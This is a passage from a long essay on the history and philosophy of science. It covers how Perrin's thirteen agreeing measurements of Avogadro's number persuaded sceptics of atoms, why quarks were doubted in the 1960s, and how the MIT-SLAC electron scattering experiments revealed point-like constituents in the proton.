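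Perrin could not count hundreds of moving grains at once, so he used a pinhole to limit his view to five or six at most and counted them at regular intervals. In one series he counted 13,000 grains at four equally spaced levels and found them in the proportions 100, 47, 22.6 and 12. If the number fell by the same fraction from each level to the next, the proportions would be 100, 48, 23 and 11.1. He varied the resin, the liquid, the temperature and the size of the grains, and in one liquid the grains were lighter than the liquid and collected at the top. His values for N stayed between 65 and 72 × 10²². As far as anyone knew before the experiment, the grains could have spread out evenly, which would have put N near zero, or all sunk to the bottom, which would have made N enormously large.

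For the second method, Perrin tested Einstein's formula directly. He and his students marked the positions of single grains every 30 seconds. In his most careful series, he avoided favouring the larger, more visible grains by always following the first one to appear in the centre of the view, then shifting the slide and repeating. He also redrew 500 displacements as if they had all started from one point, and they scattered round it as the laws of chance predict. The masses of the grains in these experiments varied by a factor of more than 15,000. The most careful series gave 68.8 × 10²².

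The third method used rotation, for which Einstein had derived a similar formula with the cube of the radius in place of the radius. A sphere one micrometre across should turn about 8 degrees in a hundredth of a second, which is too fast to follow. So Perrin made larger spheres, 13 micrometres across, with small internal flaws that served as marks, and floated them in a solution of urea. He expected them to turn about 14 degrees in a minute and measured 14.5. The measured value gives 65 × 10²² for N.

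Perrin's 1926 Nobel lecture gives a wider range, 55 to 72 × 10²², for the experiments based on Einstein's formulas, according to Chen and Hricko's summary in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*. No one found out what had gone wrong with Henri's film. The French physicist Aimé Cotton suggested that the bright lamp had disturbed the liquid, but Haw considers the question still open. Physicists set Henri's result aside because Perrin's measurements were more careful and more numerous. That was a reasonable ground, though an explanation of what went wrong would have been a stronger one.

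### Thirteen routes to one number

At the end of his book Perrin compared the values of N from thirteen kinds of measurement.

| Phenomenon | What physicists measured | N (× 10²²) |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | Friction between layers of moving gas | 62 |
| Brownian motion | Thinning of grains with height | 68.3 |
| Brownian motion | Displacement of grains | 68.8 |
| Brownian motion | Rotation of grains | 65 |
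| Brownian motion | Diffusion of grains towards a glass wall | 69 |
| Critical opalescence | Cloudiness of a fluid near its critical point | 75 |
| Blue of the sky | Brightness of the sky compared with the sun | 60 (provisional) |
| Black-body radiation | Spectrum of light from a hot cavity | 64 |
| Charged spheres in a gas | Electric charge on each sphere | 68 |
| Radioactivity | Charge carried by alpha particles | 62.5 |
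| Radioactivity | Volume of helium produced | 64 |
| Radioactivity | Rate at which radium disappears | 71 |
| Radioactivity | Energy released | 60 |

The helium method is the easiest to follow. Radium gives off alpha particles, which are fast-moving helium atoms stripped of their electrons. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger counted them by the jerks of an electrometer needle and found that a gram of pure radium emits 34 billion a second, or about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ a year. Other experimenters collected the helium gas and found that a gram of radium produces 39 cubic millimetres of it a year. A mole of gas fills 22,400 cubic centimetres, about 574,000 times as much, so it must contain about 62 × 10²² atoms. This calculation does not depend on resin grains or Einstein's formula.

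The sky is blue because air scatters blue light more strongly than red. The amount of scattering depends on how many molecules a given mass of air contains, so one can calculate N by comparing the brightness of the sky with that of the sun. Perrin's colleague Léon Brillouin did this on Monte Rosa in the Alps, above most of the dust.

X-rays later provided another way to find N. A crystal deflects X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing of its atoms. Neighbouring atoms in common salt are 2.82 × 10⁻⁸ centimetres apart, and a mole of salt fills 27.0 cubic centimetres. Dividing this volume by the cube of the spacing gives 1.20 × 10²⁴ atoms, half of them sodium, so N is 60 × 10²². Physicists at first used N to work out the spacing, so this method became an independent check only in the 1920s, when they learned to measure X-ray wavelengths with ruled gratings.

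The values in Perrin's table agree well, but less closely than popular accounts suggest. The largest is a quarter above the smallest. Perrin settled on 68.5, which is 14 per cent above the modern value of 60.2, so his emulsions were less exact than he believed. The thirteen routes are also not fully independent. Four use Brownian motion, four use radioactivity, and the opalescence and the blue of the sky both depend on a theory of how light scatters from small irregularities in density. It would be fairer to count six kinds of phenomenon, which is still a lot given that, before the measurements, the answers could have differed by factors of thousands.

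Physicists came to believe in atoms without firing particles at them, though people often suppose otherwise. None of Perrin's thirteen routes is an experiment in which physicists direct a beam at a target and infer what is inside from how the particles bounce off. Rutherford's evidence for the atomic nucleus did come from such an experiment, but he published it in 1911, after Ostwald had changed his mind. Two of Perrin's routes use scattered light, but only to count molecules.

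### Who changed their minds

Perrin's own opinion shifted between 1901 and 1911. In a 1901 article he called the choice between continuous and discontinuous matter philosophical and a question of taste, and in 1911 he published another called "The reality of molecules". Coko points out that Perrin's doctoral research in the 1890s had already aimed to provide evidence for atoms, so this was not a conversion from disbelief. In 1901 he thought the existing evidence weak, because the kinetic theory's assumptions had been chosen to fit the facts it explained. But he also wrote, several years before he had such evidence, that the argument would become strong if quite different phenomena gave the same values for molecular quantities.

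Ostwald dropped his opposition to atoms around 1909. In a new edition of his chemistry textbook, he cited as evidence the counting of ions in gases and the agreement between Brownian motion and the kinetic theory. Poincaré, who had once called atoms an indifferent hypothesis, said in 1912 that the chemists' atom was now a reality.

Mach remained unconvinced. In 1910 he wrote, in a reply to Planck, that if belief in atoms was essential to physics, he would rather not count as a physicist. Einstein, late in life, nonetheless remembered him as one of the sceptics whom this evidence had convinced.

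Perrin showed how someone could hold that position without denying any measurement. Each of his thirteen routes gives an equation with N on one side and measurable quantities on the other. Setting the right-hand sides equal eliminates N and leaves twelve equations that mention only things we can observe. With one of them, we can measure the brightness of the yellow light from a furnace and predict how fast grains of resin spread through water. Mach could have accepted all twelve equations as economical summaries of experience. But he would have had no idea why the light of a furnace should have anything to do with resin in water, and it is hard to imagine anyone looking for such a connection without first thinking of molecules. The agreement on N made instrumentalism about molecules much less attractive, though it did not refute it.

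### Why the agreement was persuasive

Philosophers have offered at least six explanations of what Perrin's evidence proved and how. Wesley Salmon compared Perrin's reasoning to finding a common cause. If several witnesses who have never met tell the same detailed story, the most likely explanation is that the event happened. Likewise, many unrelated phenomena yield the same N, most likely because molecules are involved in all of them.

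Such an argument is only as good as the independence of the measurements. Coko distinguishes two kinds of independence. The methods should rest on different assumptions, so that one mistake cannot affect them all, and the people using them should not have adjusted their results to match. Perrin remarked that he had been lucky in the second respect, because most of the other measurements were made at the same time as his, by people who did not know his results. There was at least one exception. Einstein had estimated N from the way sugar diffuses through water and thickens it, and got 40 × 10²². When one of Perrin's students tested part of the theory on gamboge and it failed, Einstein rechecked his calculation, found a mistake, and obtained 65 × 10²². The mistake was real, but he looked for it because the numbers disagreed. If a mistake had made the numbers agree, it might have gone unnoticed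 for longer.

Peter Achinstein puts more weight on eliminating other causes. In his account, Perrin could argue from Brownian motion to molecules because Gouy and others had ruled out traffic, currents and light, and because the experimental results were then very probable if molecules existed. Both steps matter, but their dates suggest that elimination only made molecules the leading candidate and that Perrin's numbers persuaded people to accept them. Gouy had finished most of his work by 1889, but Ostwald did not accept molecules for another twenty years. The suspicion about electrical forces also lasted until Perrin had numbers.

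Stathis Psillos combines these considerations using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. He compares how likely the agreement on N would be if atoms existed with how likely it would be if they did not. If it would be a thousand times more likely with atoms, someone who initially gave atoms a one in ten chance of existing should end up 99 per cent confident in them, while someone who started at one in a hundred thousand should end up only 1 per cent confident. The argument therefore works only if atoms were already reasonably plausible, and Psillos thinks the elimination of rival explanations made them so.

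This lays out the reasoning clearly and avoids the base-rate mistake that Magnus and Callender found in arguments about science as a whole. The numbers are only illustrative, though, since nobody knows how to calculate the chance that thirteen methods would agree if atoms did not exist. Chen and Hricko also object that it is unclear which hypothesis is becoming more probable. If the hypothesis is only that matter is discontinuous, they doubt that it explained enough on its own to be plausible beforehand. If it is the full atomic theory of 1909, much of it was false.

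Robert Hudson denies that Perrin's case rested on the agreement of many methods. He argues that Perrin trusted one method above the others, the thinning of grains with height, and used it as a standard to check the rest. Perrin did describe this method as direct and capable of unlimited precision. But he also wrote of his "liveliest emotion" on finding that it gave the same number as the viscosity of gases, which would be a strange reaction if he had thought the method needed no support. It also turned out to be a poor standard for correcting other estimates, because its value was about 13 per cent too high, while the much rougher calculation from gas viscosity was within 3 per cent of the modern figure.

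According to van Fraassen, Perrin completed the empirical grounding of the kinetic theory, which meant determining each of its quantities by measurement, with consistent results. By 1908 physicists had enough equations connecting the masses, speeds and sizes of molecules that a value for any one of the unknown quantities would determine the others, and Perrin supplied one. Van Fraassen adds that Perrin took the existence of molecules for granted in his theoretical work, and that his success ended the idea that physics might do better with a rival to atomic theories. He thinks it is a misreading to treat the experiments as proof that molecules exist.

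Van Fraassen accurately describes what the physicists had to do, but his account of what they concluded is less convincing. Perrin, Ostwald and Poincaré all said they now accepted atoms as real, and van Fraassen has to reply that scientists do not distinguish as carefully as philosophers between believing a theory and adopting it as the best way forward. That may be true of scientists in general, but it seems unlikely of Poincaré, who had written at length about this distinction.

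Chen and Hricko propose that counting was what mattered. According to their number-per-unit criterion, if experimenters can determine how many individual things of some kind are in a given quantity of matter, they have good reason to believe that those things exist as separate bodies. Perrin had used a similar argument. He pointed out that the formulas of chemistry would be the same however small atoms were, whereas a definite value for N shows where the division of matter stops, at least for molecules.

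The criterion is not meant to be infallible. Chen and Hricko restrict it to experiments because one can also count the characters in a novel. A more serious difficulty is that a count may depend on units people chose. A kilogram of water contains exactly a thousand grams, but this doesn't show that water comes in separate one-gram pieces, because people chose the size of the gram. To tell a real count from a count of arbitrary portions, we need evidence that the thing itself determines the size of the portions. For molecules, the evidence was that measurements of resin grains, radium and the sky all gave roughly the same number, without anyone having arranged it. The counting criterion therefore depends on agreement between methods. The same difficulty applies to counts of the features in a neural network, since the number may reflect the network or the settings of the method used to find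 them.

Most of these accounts are compatible, because the evidence built up in stages. Experimenters first ruled out the obvious alternative explanations. Perrin then used the remaining one to calculate the number of molecules, and his result agreed with others that did not depend on his assumptions. That agreement persuaded the most people, so Salmon and Coko seem closest to explaining why the doubters changed their minds.

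### What remained unconfirmed

Perrin showed that matter consists of separate particles and roughly how many there are in a mole, but he did not show that they matched his description. The balls in his calculations could not exist, as van Fraassen notes, because nothing can be both perfectly hard and perfectly elastic. Perrin's own book reported that an alpha particle goes straight through about 100,000 atoms of aluminium before it stops, which is evidence against solid balls. He also described the atoms of an element as identical and indivisible, but most elements turned out to have atoms of several weights, and physicists have learned to split atoms.

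Chen and Hricko go further and argue that Perrin did not confirm the kinetic theory or Einstein's theory of Brownian motion either, because he used equations from both theories as tools for finding N, and using a tool does not confirm it. This seems too strict. Both theories assume that a grain has the same average energy of motion as a molecule, whatever its size. If that were false, heavy and light grains would have given different values for N. Perrin varied the mass of his grains by a factor of 70,000 and N hardly changed, so the assumption passed a real test.

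The test covered only the movement and rotation of grains in a liquid. The same principle of equal sharing still gave the wrong specific heats for gases whose molecules vibrate, the problem that had troubled Maxwell. In 1911 Perrin presented his results at the first Solvay conference, a meeting of leading physicists in Brussels where specific heats were a main topic.

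## Quarks as a classification scheme, 1964 to 1968

By the mid-1960s physicists had discovered about a hundred kinds of hadron, the particles that feel the strong nuclear force. Apart from the proton and neutron, nearly all were short-lived products of cosmic rays and accelerator collisions. In 1964 Murray Gell-Mann and George Zweig independently showed how to build every known hadron from three kinds of simpler particle, which Gell-Mann named quarks. The scheme sorted hadrons well, but most physicists did not believe that hadrons contained quarks, and for several years they had good reasons for doubt.

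### Families of eight and ten

Physicists sorted hadrons by a few whole numbers, including electric charge, in units of the proton's charge, and baryon number, which is 1 for baryons (the proton, the neutron and their heavier relatives) and 0 for mesons such as the pion. In the 1950s they added strangeness to explain why some particles that were abundant in collisions decayed so slowly. The kaon, a meson, lasts about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. According to *How quarks made their entrance into our worldview* (Engelen, 2024), this is at least a hundred billion times longer than a decay through the strong force should take. If kaons have strangeness, pions have none, and the strong force cannot change total strangeness, a kaon can decay into pions only through a much weaker force.

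In 1961 Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman independently noticed that hadrons of the same spin form families when arranged by charge and strangeness. Gell-Mann's report *The Eightfold Way* put the eight known baryons in one family and the pions and kaons in another, which needed one more member to make eight. The families follow from a mathematical symmetry, SU(3), which allows only certain family sizes, including 1, 3, 8, 10 and 27.

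Nine heavier baryons seemed to belong to a family of ten. Four had strangeness 0 and a mass of about 1,230 MeV (physicists give masses as energies, and the proton's is 938 MeV). Three had strangeness −1 and a mass of about 1,385 MeV, and two had strangeness −2 and a mass of about 1,530 MeV. The mass rose by about 150 MeV at each step, so the missing particle should have strangeness −3 and be about 150 MeV heavier than the last two. According to Encyclopedia.pub, Gell-Mann predicted in 1962 that it would have a charge of −1 and a mass near 1,680 MeV, and a group at Brookhaven found a closely matching particle, the omega-minus, in 1964.

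Gell-Mann predicted the omega-minus from SU(3) symmetry alone, more than a year before he proposed quarks. Its discovery was direct evidence for SU(3), and it supported quarks only to the extent that they explained why hadrons have this symmetry, though Engelen calls it a spectacular confirmation of the quark model.

### Building hadrons from three quarks

No known particles formed a family of three. Gell-Mann and Zweig supposed that its members were the constituents of all the others. The up quark has charge 2/3, and the down and strange quarks each have charge −1/3. Only the strange quark has strangeness, −1. Every quark has baryon number 1/3, so a baryon needs three of them:

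proton (up, up, down): 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1

neutron (up, down, down): 2/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

omega-minus (strange, strange, strange): −1/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 = −1

The omega-minus gets its strangeness of −3 from its three strange quarks. The quarks' fractional charges follow from the delta, a baryon with four versions whose charges are 2, 1, 0 and −1. If the version with charge 2 consists of three identical quarks, each must have charge 2/3.

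There are exactly ten ways to choose three quarks from three kinds when repeats are allowed, and they match the family of ten.

| Strange quarks | Combinations | Baryon | Mass (MeV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | uuu, uud, udd, ddd | Delta | about 1,230 |
| 1 | uus, uds, dds | Sigma-star | about 1,385 |
| 2 | uss, dss | Xi-star | about 1,530 |
| 3 | sss | Omega-minus | 1,672 |

The equal steps in mass make sense if a strange quark is about 150 MeV heavier than the other two. The proton's family of eight comes from the same list of ten combinations. The three combinations of identical quarks are excluded, and uds counts twice because its quarks can combine in two ways, giving 10 − 3 + 1 = 8. A meson consists of a quark and an antiquark, and each kind of antiquark has the opposite charge to its matching quark. Three kinds of each make nine pairs, which form a family of eight and one left over.

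The quark scheme was also more restrictive than the symmetry. SU(3) alone would allow a family of 27 baryons, but three quarks can form only families of 1, 8 and 10. They cannot form a baryon with strangeness +1, for example. Chemists had used a similar argument when they counted the isomers of benzene. A hadron that the scheme did not allow would have been evidence against quarks, just as an extra isomer would have been evidence against Kekulé's ring.

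### Zweig's aces

The unexpected decay of the phi meson led Zweig to quarks, which he called aces. The phi can decay into a rho meson and a pion, which leaves plenty of energy over, or into two kaons, which leaves hardly any. So physicists expected mostly rhos and pions, but in April 1963 an experimental group reported only kaons. The group thought its estimates were too uncertain for this to matter. In *Memories of Murray and the Quark Model*, Zweig (2010) recalls calculating that the decay into a rho and a pion was at least a hundred times rarer than expected.

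Zweig explained this by supposing that the phi consists of a strange ace and its antiparticle, while rhos and pions contain only the other two kinds of ace. When a meson decays, its two constituents move apart, a new ace and antiace appear between them, and each old constituent pairs up with a new one. Both products of a phi decay must then contain a strange constituent, so the phi can decay into kaons but not into a rho and a pion. Zweig simply ruled out the possibility that the original ace and antiace destroy each other.

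He also assumed that the squares of meson masses depend on the squares of their constituents' masses. The K-star meson has one strange constituent and one ordinary one, so its squared mass should lie halfway between those of the rho and the phi:

K-star mass² = (rho mass² + phi mass²) ÷ 2

With modern masses of 775 and 1,019 MeV, this gives 905 MeV. The measured mass is about 892.

Because aces moved, paired up and decayed according to rules, Zweig found it hard to imagine that they were not real. When Zweig explained his ideas to Gell-Mann in 1964, Gell-Mann replied that "the concrete quark model" was for blockheads. Richard Feynman, who had been Zweig's thesis adviser, argued that the phi could turn into other mesons that do decay into rhos and pions, so nothing could suppress the phi's decay into them. Zweig's account of the phi was better evidence for constituents than the families were,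 because it used constituents to explain a process, but its central rule had no justification beyond its success.

### What Gell-Mann meant by "mathematical"

Gell-Mann was much more cautious. He began *A schematic model of baryons and mesons* (1964) by praising a rival approach, the bootstrap, in which hadrons have no fundamental constituents. At the end, he speculated about how quarks would behave if they were physical particles with a finite mass, rather than the "purely mathematical entities" they would be if their mass were infinite. He added that a search at the largest accelerators would "help to reassure us of the non-existence of real quarks".

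No collision could free an infinitely heavy particle, so "mathematical" might mean permanently trapped inside hadrons. Gell-Mann later said he had meant this. In a 1997 interview, *Writing up the quarks. Real, mathematical or fictitious particles*, he explained that he had kept "real" for particles that can come out and be seen on their own. He had imagined philosophers asking how he could call a particle real if it never came out. He called this choice of words a huge mistake. He also pointed out that in 1966 he had compared mathematical quarks to light quarks behind an infinitely high barrier, which is close to what physicists now believe.

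Gell-Mann's 1966 conference address, *Current Topics in Particle Physics*, does contain the comparison, but the rest of the passage fits his later account less well. He called quarks "hypothetical and probably fictitious". Even when he considered light quarks behind a very high barrier, he found it "difficult to believe" that hadrons consist primarily of quarks, because hadrons seemed to consist mostly of one another. He was questioning what hadrons contain, not whether the contents can escape. In 1972 lectures that Zweig quotes, Gell-Mann warned that theorists might end up with "real quarks, and perhaps even with free real quarks". If "real" had meant only "able to come out", he would not have needed to add "free". Permanent confinement was clearly among the possibilities he had in mind, but these texts do not show that he believed hadrons contained quarks.

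Gell-Mann did not need to believe that quarks were real, given how he used them. He wrote down equations for imaginary quarks, derived relations between measurable quantities, then kept the relations and discarded the quarks. He compared this to a French recipe for cooking pheasant between two slices of veal, which are then thrown away. One such relation, combined with an approximation, connects the radioactive decay of the neutron with the rate at which pions scatter from protons, and it agreed well with experiment. Perrin had described a similar procedure for eliminating Avogadro's number, N, from his equations.

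### The bootstrap

According to the bootstrap theory, every hadron is a composite of other hadrons and none is fundamental. Jaffe (1998), in *One Theorist's Perspective on Four Eras of Electron-Proton Scattering*, recalls that students were told that a proton was a neutron plus a pion, a neutron was a proton plus a pion, and a pion was a proton plus an antineutron. The circularity was deliberate, because supporters hoped that only one set of particles could hold one another together consistently. The theory would then determine the properties of hadrons without assuming any basic ingredients. Rajasekaran, in *From Atoms to Quarks and Beyond*, recalls that the theory's leading advocate, Geoffrey Chew, claimed in a lecture in Bombay that he could prove that nothing more elementary than hadrons could exist.

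Physicists usually calculated by starting with free particles and adding small corrections for the forces between them. The strong force is too strong for the corrections to be small, so bootstrap theorists worked instead with what goes into a collision and what comes out.

A related method, Regge theory, described the data well. It groups hadrons into series in which spin rises in a straight line with the square of the mass. In Gell-Mann's 1966 figures, one series has a particle of spin 1/2 at 0.94 GeV (1 GeV is 1,000 MeV) and another of spin 5/2 at 1.68 GeV, and their squared masses differ by 1.9 GeV². A second series has particles of spin 3/2 and 7/2 at 1.24 and 1.92 GeV, and their squared masses differ by 2.1 GeV². Two extra units of spin therefore add about the same amount to the squared mass in both series. Physicists could extend the same lines to describe how hadrons scatter off each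 other at high energies.

Gell-Mann thought the quark and bootstrap pictures might both be correct. In 1972 he compared them to wave mechanics and matrix mechanics, two forms of quantum theory that use different mathematics but give the same predictions. If he had been right, choosing between the pictures would have been like choosing between the two sums for the activation (4, 2).

### Four objections to quarks as constituents

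The physicist Henry Kendall shared the 1990 Nobel Prize for experiments that helped change physicists' minds about quarks. In his Nobel lecture, *Deep Inelastic Scattering* (1990), Kendall listed four problems that had put most theorists off quarks.

Physicists searched for free quarks and found none. They could knock electrons out of atoms and protons out of nuclei, and Kendall writes that they had never before met a constituent they could not get out. They looked for quarks in accelerator collisions and cosmic rays, and tested ordinary matter with versions of Robert Millikan's oil-drop experiment, which measures the charge on a tiny droplet. The lightest quark should be stable, because ordinary particles have whole-number charges and a quark could not decay into them alone. Quarks left over from the distant past should therefore still exist, and Gell-Mann suggested that there might be some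 in the earth's crust. Time's *Physics* reported a proposal by two British scientists to search 30 miles up, in the lower ionosphere.

If accelerators lacked the energy to produce quarks, quarks had to be very heavy and very strongly bound. If a quark had a mass of 5 GeV, about five times the proton's, a quark and an antiquark would together have 10 GeV. The pion they are supposed to form has only 0.14 GeV, so binding would have to cancel more than 98 per cent of their mass. By comparison, a proton and a neutron lose about 0.1 per cent of their mass when they bind to form a nucleus. Kendall says that such strong binding led to wrong predictions about how hadrons scatter. Gell-Mann also doubted that such a deeply bound state would look like one quark and one antiquark, rather than a "terrible mixture" with extra quark-antiquark pairs.

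Quarks also seemed to violate the exclusion principle, which forbids identical particles of spin 1/2 from sharing a state. The omega-minus has spin 3/2, so the spins of its three strange quarks must all point the same way. In the simplest arrangement, the quarks also move in the same way, so all three share a state. In his 1966 address, Gell-Mann assumed that quarks behave unlike other particles of spin 1/2, but he also mentioned a more complicated arrangement that would obey the principle. Zweig expected someone to find a solution eventually.

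Finally, nobody had reliably detected a fractional charge, and physicists had long regarded whole-number charges as a basic fact about matter. Some theorists avoided fractional charges by proposing more kinds of quark with whole-number charges, but this made the scheme more complicated.

All of these objections except the one from the exclusion principle would disappear if something trapped light quarks permanently. Nobody would then see a free quark or a fractional charge, and quarks would not need to be heavy. Physicists later answered the objections with confinement and a new property of quarks, colour. But in 1967 they knew of no force that could trap a particle permanently, and proposing one would have been a convenient excuse for the failure of every search.

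### The evidence in 1967

Earlier attempts to build hadrons from a few constituents gave physicists another reason for caution. In the 1950s Shoichi Sakata had proposed that all hadrons consist of protons, neutrons, lambda baryons and their antiparticles. His model predicted the right mesons but also many baryons that nobody had observed, as Brown explains in the 1966 magazine article *Quark Ways to Particle Symmetry*. A scheme could therefore classify a large group of hadrons correctly and still be wrong about their constituents.

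Quarks did better with baryons, and they were useful for more than sorting them. The simplest quark model gives a ratio of −1.5 between the magnetic moments of the proton and the neutron, and the measured ratio is −1.46. Theorists could also use quarks to compare how often different particles collide. A pion has two quarks and a proton has three, so a pion and a proton can form 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of quarks, while two protons can form 3 × 3 = 9. If each pair is equally likely to interact, pion-proton and proton-proton collisions should occur in the ratio 2 to 3. Gell-Mann called this rule a striking success. But theorists could also derive the magnetic ratio from SU(6), a larger symmetry that includes spin, and Gell-Mann treated the collision rule as an assumption about the symmetry of hadrons' interactions.

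Physicists who doubted quarks could predict the omega-minus, and much else, from symmetry alone, whereas Ostwald and Duhem had needed the atomists' diagrams to predict the number of isomers. This was the main difference between the two disputes. The doubters had more trouble explaining why hadrons appeared only in families of 1, 8 and 10. The classification was therefore strong evidence that hadrons have some structure with the symmetry of three quarks, and weaker evidence that quarks are objects inside them.

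Brown made the case for using quarks without settling whether they were real. If physicists had only ever seen nuclei with two or more particles in them, he argued, they would have invented protons and neutrons anyway and understood nuclei just as well. But people say that nuclei consist of protons and neutrons, he wrote, because the properties of nuclei add up correctly and because experimenters have probes that can break a nucleus into protons and neutrons without disturbing their internal structure. Quarks met only the first of these conditions.

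Physicists also lacked anything like Perrin's agreement between independent measurements. Their two ways of estimating a quark's mass gave very different results. The pattern of hadron masses suggested about 0.3 GeV, a third of the proton's mass, while the failure to produce free quarks suggested many GeV, unless quarks could never leave hadrons.

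## Scattering from Rutherford's nucleus to the quarks in the proton

In late 1967, physicists from the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began firing electrons at protons hard enough to break them up. The electrons bounced off far more often than expected, which suggested that protons contain small, hard objects. It took several more years of experiments, including some with neutrinos at the European laboratory CERN, to show that these objects have the spin and charges of quarks. The physicists' reasoning built on the method Ernest Rutherford used to find the atomic nucleus in 1911.

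### Rutherford's nucleus

A bullet that hits a bale of hay goes more or less straight through, because each stalk can only nudge it. If there are a few steel balls in the hay, most bullets still go through, but now and then one bounces back. A person who counts the bounces can infer, without opening the bale, that there is something hard inside.

How a charged particle scatters depends on how tightly the target's charge is packed. Positive charges repel each other more strongly as they get closer. But a particle inside a large, diffuse ball of positive charge has charge on every side, and the pushes partly cancel, so the push is strongest at the surface. If the same charge fills a ball with a ten-thousandth of the radius, the particle can get ten thousand times closer to the centre before the pushes start to cancel, and the strongest push is a hundred million times greater.

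In the early 1900s J. J. Thomson pictured the atom as a diffuse ball of positive charge with electrons inside it. According to Live Science's *What is the 'Gold Foil Experiment'?*, such an atom could deflect an alpha particle by at most 0.06 degrees. A particle crossing a thin gold foil would meet about a thousand atoms, but they would deflect it in random directions, and the total deflection would rarely be much more than half a degree.

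Rutherford recalled in a late lecture, reprinted in Pomona College's *Rutherford's incredible event*, that Hans Geiger had usually found alpha particles deflected by about one degree. Rutherford then suggested that Ernest Marsden, a student, look for large deflections. Geiger and Marsden (1909), in *On a Diffuse Reflection of the α-Particles*, reported that about one alpha particle in 8,000 came back from a platinum plate.

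Rutherford concluded that each atom has a strong charge concentrated at its centre, in what he later called the nucleus. He calculated that the number of particles arriving at a detector at angle θ should be proportional to

1 ÷ sin⁴(θ/2)

This is 16 at 60° and about 1.8 at 120°, so nine times as many particles should arrive at 60° as at 120°. In 1913 Geiger and Marsden tested the law between 5° and 150°, where it predicts that the count falls 240,000-fold, and their results followed it closely. They counted faint flashes on a zinc sulphide screen by eye. The University of Virginia's *Rutherford Scattering* explains that an observer had to sit in the dark for half an hour before counting and could count reliably for only a minute at a time.

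By then the agreement on N had convinced most scientists that atoms exist. Rutherford (1911) takes this for granted in *The Scattering of the α and β Rays* and proposes to use the deflections to study the "electrical structure of the atom".

Rutherford's experiment could show that the nucleus was small, but not how small. Amsler (2025), in *Key Historical Experiments in Hadron Physics*, points out that the alpha particles were too slow to reach the gold nuclei and turned back well outside them. A smaller nucleus would have scattered them in the same way. Physicists call a particle "point-like" when, as here, it is smaller than their experiments can measure.

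### The MIT-SLAC experiment

In the 1950s at Stanford, Robert Hofstadter began firing electrons at protons. Electrons make better projectiles than alpha particles because they have no known internal structure and physicists can calculate their electrical interactions very accurately. Any unexpected result must therefore come from the target.

The momentum transfer, Q, measures how hard an electron hits its target, and harder hits reveal finer detail. The rate at which electrons bounce off a point charge falls roughly as 1/Q⁴, so doubling Q reduces it by a factor of 16. Riordan (1992), in *The Discovery of Quarks*, reports that in the first measurements at SLAC the rate for protons fell roughly as 1/Q¹², so doubling Q reduced it by a factor of about 4,000. Physicists inferred that the proton was a soft ball, about 10⁻¹³ centimetres in size, with no hard core.

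Those collisions were elastic, meaning that the proton stayed whole. Friedman explains in *Exploring the Structure of the Proton* that elastic scattering depends on the proton's charge averaged over time, while a collision that breaks up the proton can act as a snapshot. Similarly, a short exposure of a swarm shows individual bees that a long exposure would blur together. In 1967, few physicists expected a snapshot of the proton to show distinct objects inside it.

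Jerome Friedman and Henry Kendall of MIT and Richard Taylor of SLAC led the experiment. A two-mile accelerator fired electrons with energies of up to 21 GeV into liquid hydrogen, whose nuclei are single protons. Magnets bent the paths of electrons scattered at a chosen angle. The paths of higher-energy electrons bend less, so the team could select electrons of a chosen energy. They did not try to detect the debris of the proton.

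For an electron that arrives with energy E and leaves with energy E′ at an angle θ, the energy loss ν and the square of the momentum transfer are

ν = E − E′

Q² = 4EE′ sin²(θ/2)

An electron that arrives with 17 GeV and scatters at 10° with 10 GeV has lost 7 GeV, and its Q² is about 5.2 GeV². Bloom, Coward and colleagues used beams of 7 to 17 GeV and reached a Q² of 7.4 GeV² in *High Energy Inelastic e-p Scattering at 6° and 10°* (1969).

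To design the equipment, the team had to forecast how many electrons to expect. Kendall recalls that nobody considered point-like constituents at this stage. The forecast combined data on how protons absorb light with the steep fall seen in elastic scattering, and it was too low by a factor of between 10 and 100. Some physicists, however, had suspected that the total scattering might not fall off quickly, Physics Today reported in January 1970. In that case, collisions that broke the proton would have to make up for the missing elastic ones.

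The excess appeared in the first run, in autumn 1967, but it could have been an artefact. Electrons give off photons when something deflects them and as they pass through matter, so an electron that had bounced elastically could lose energy to a photon and look like one that had broken a proton. Subtracting such cases required measurements at many beam energies. The MIT and SLAC groups made the corrections separately, with different approximations, and their results agreed to within a few per cent. By spring 1968 they knew that radiation could not explain the excess. Both analyses used the same data, but they were an important check because no other accelerator could have repeated the whole experiment.

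After the corrections, the rate still fell steeply with Q² when the electron only raised the proton to an excited state, but it fell slowly when the electron hit hard enough to produce debris with a total mass above about 2 GeV.

Friedman presented the results at a conference in Vienna in 1968. His colleagues had voted, against his wishes, that he not mention point-like objects. SLAC's director, Wolfgang Panofsky, did not know about the vote and told the same conference that the data might be evidence of "point-like, charged structures" inside the proton.

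### Scaling and partons

Physicists express the rate of inelastic scattering as the rate for a point charge multiplied by

W₂ + 2W₁ tan²(θ/2)

W₁ and W₂ are called structure functions, and they contain everything about the proton that one can learn by counting scattered electrons in this way. In general, each depends on both ν and Q². But according to Europhysics News (1990), the SLAC theorist James Bjorken had predicted in 1967 that this would become simpler in violent collisions. The quantity νW₂, now usually written F₂, should then depend only on the ratio

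x = Q² ÷ (2Mν)

where M is the mass of the proton. In April 1968 Bjorken suggested that Kendall plot the data in this way. The measurements from different beam energies fell approximately on a single curve, a result known as scaling.

For example, an electron with a Q² of 2 GeV² and an energy loss of 4.3 GeV has an x of 0.25, and so does one with a Q² of 6 GeV² and an energy loss of 12.8 GeV. The experiment gave the same F₂ for both, within the errors. Over the same range of Q², the proton's size reduces elastic scattering by a factor of nearly forty relative to scattering from a point.

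Scaling suggests point-like constituents because a diffuse object has a size. Once Q is large enough to resolve that size, fewer electrons should bounce off, and F₂ should fall at fixed x. If F₂ depends only on x, a ratio without units, the data contain no sign of such a size.

Bjorken had derived scaling from abstract relations between electric and weak currents, which many of the experimenters found hard to follow. Richard Feynman gave them a simpler account when he visited SLAC in August 1968. He had been thinking about collisions between protons and supposed that protons consist of point-like "partons". Bjorken had described a similar picture in lectures the year before, but Feynman connected it to the new data.

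Feynman imagined watching the collision from a frame in which the proton moves at nearly the speed of light. In that frame, relativity flattens the proton into a thin disc and slows everything that happens inside it. As *Analytic Methods for Perturbative Quantum Chromodynamics* (2026) explains, the electron crosses the disc in much less time than the partons need to affect one another. It therefore bounces elastically off one parton as if that parton were free.

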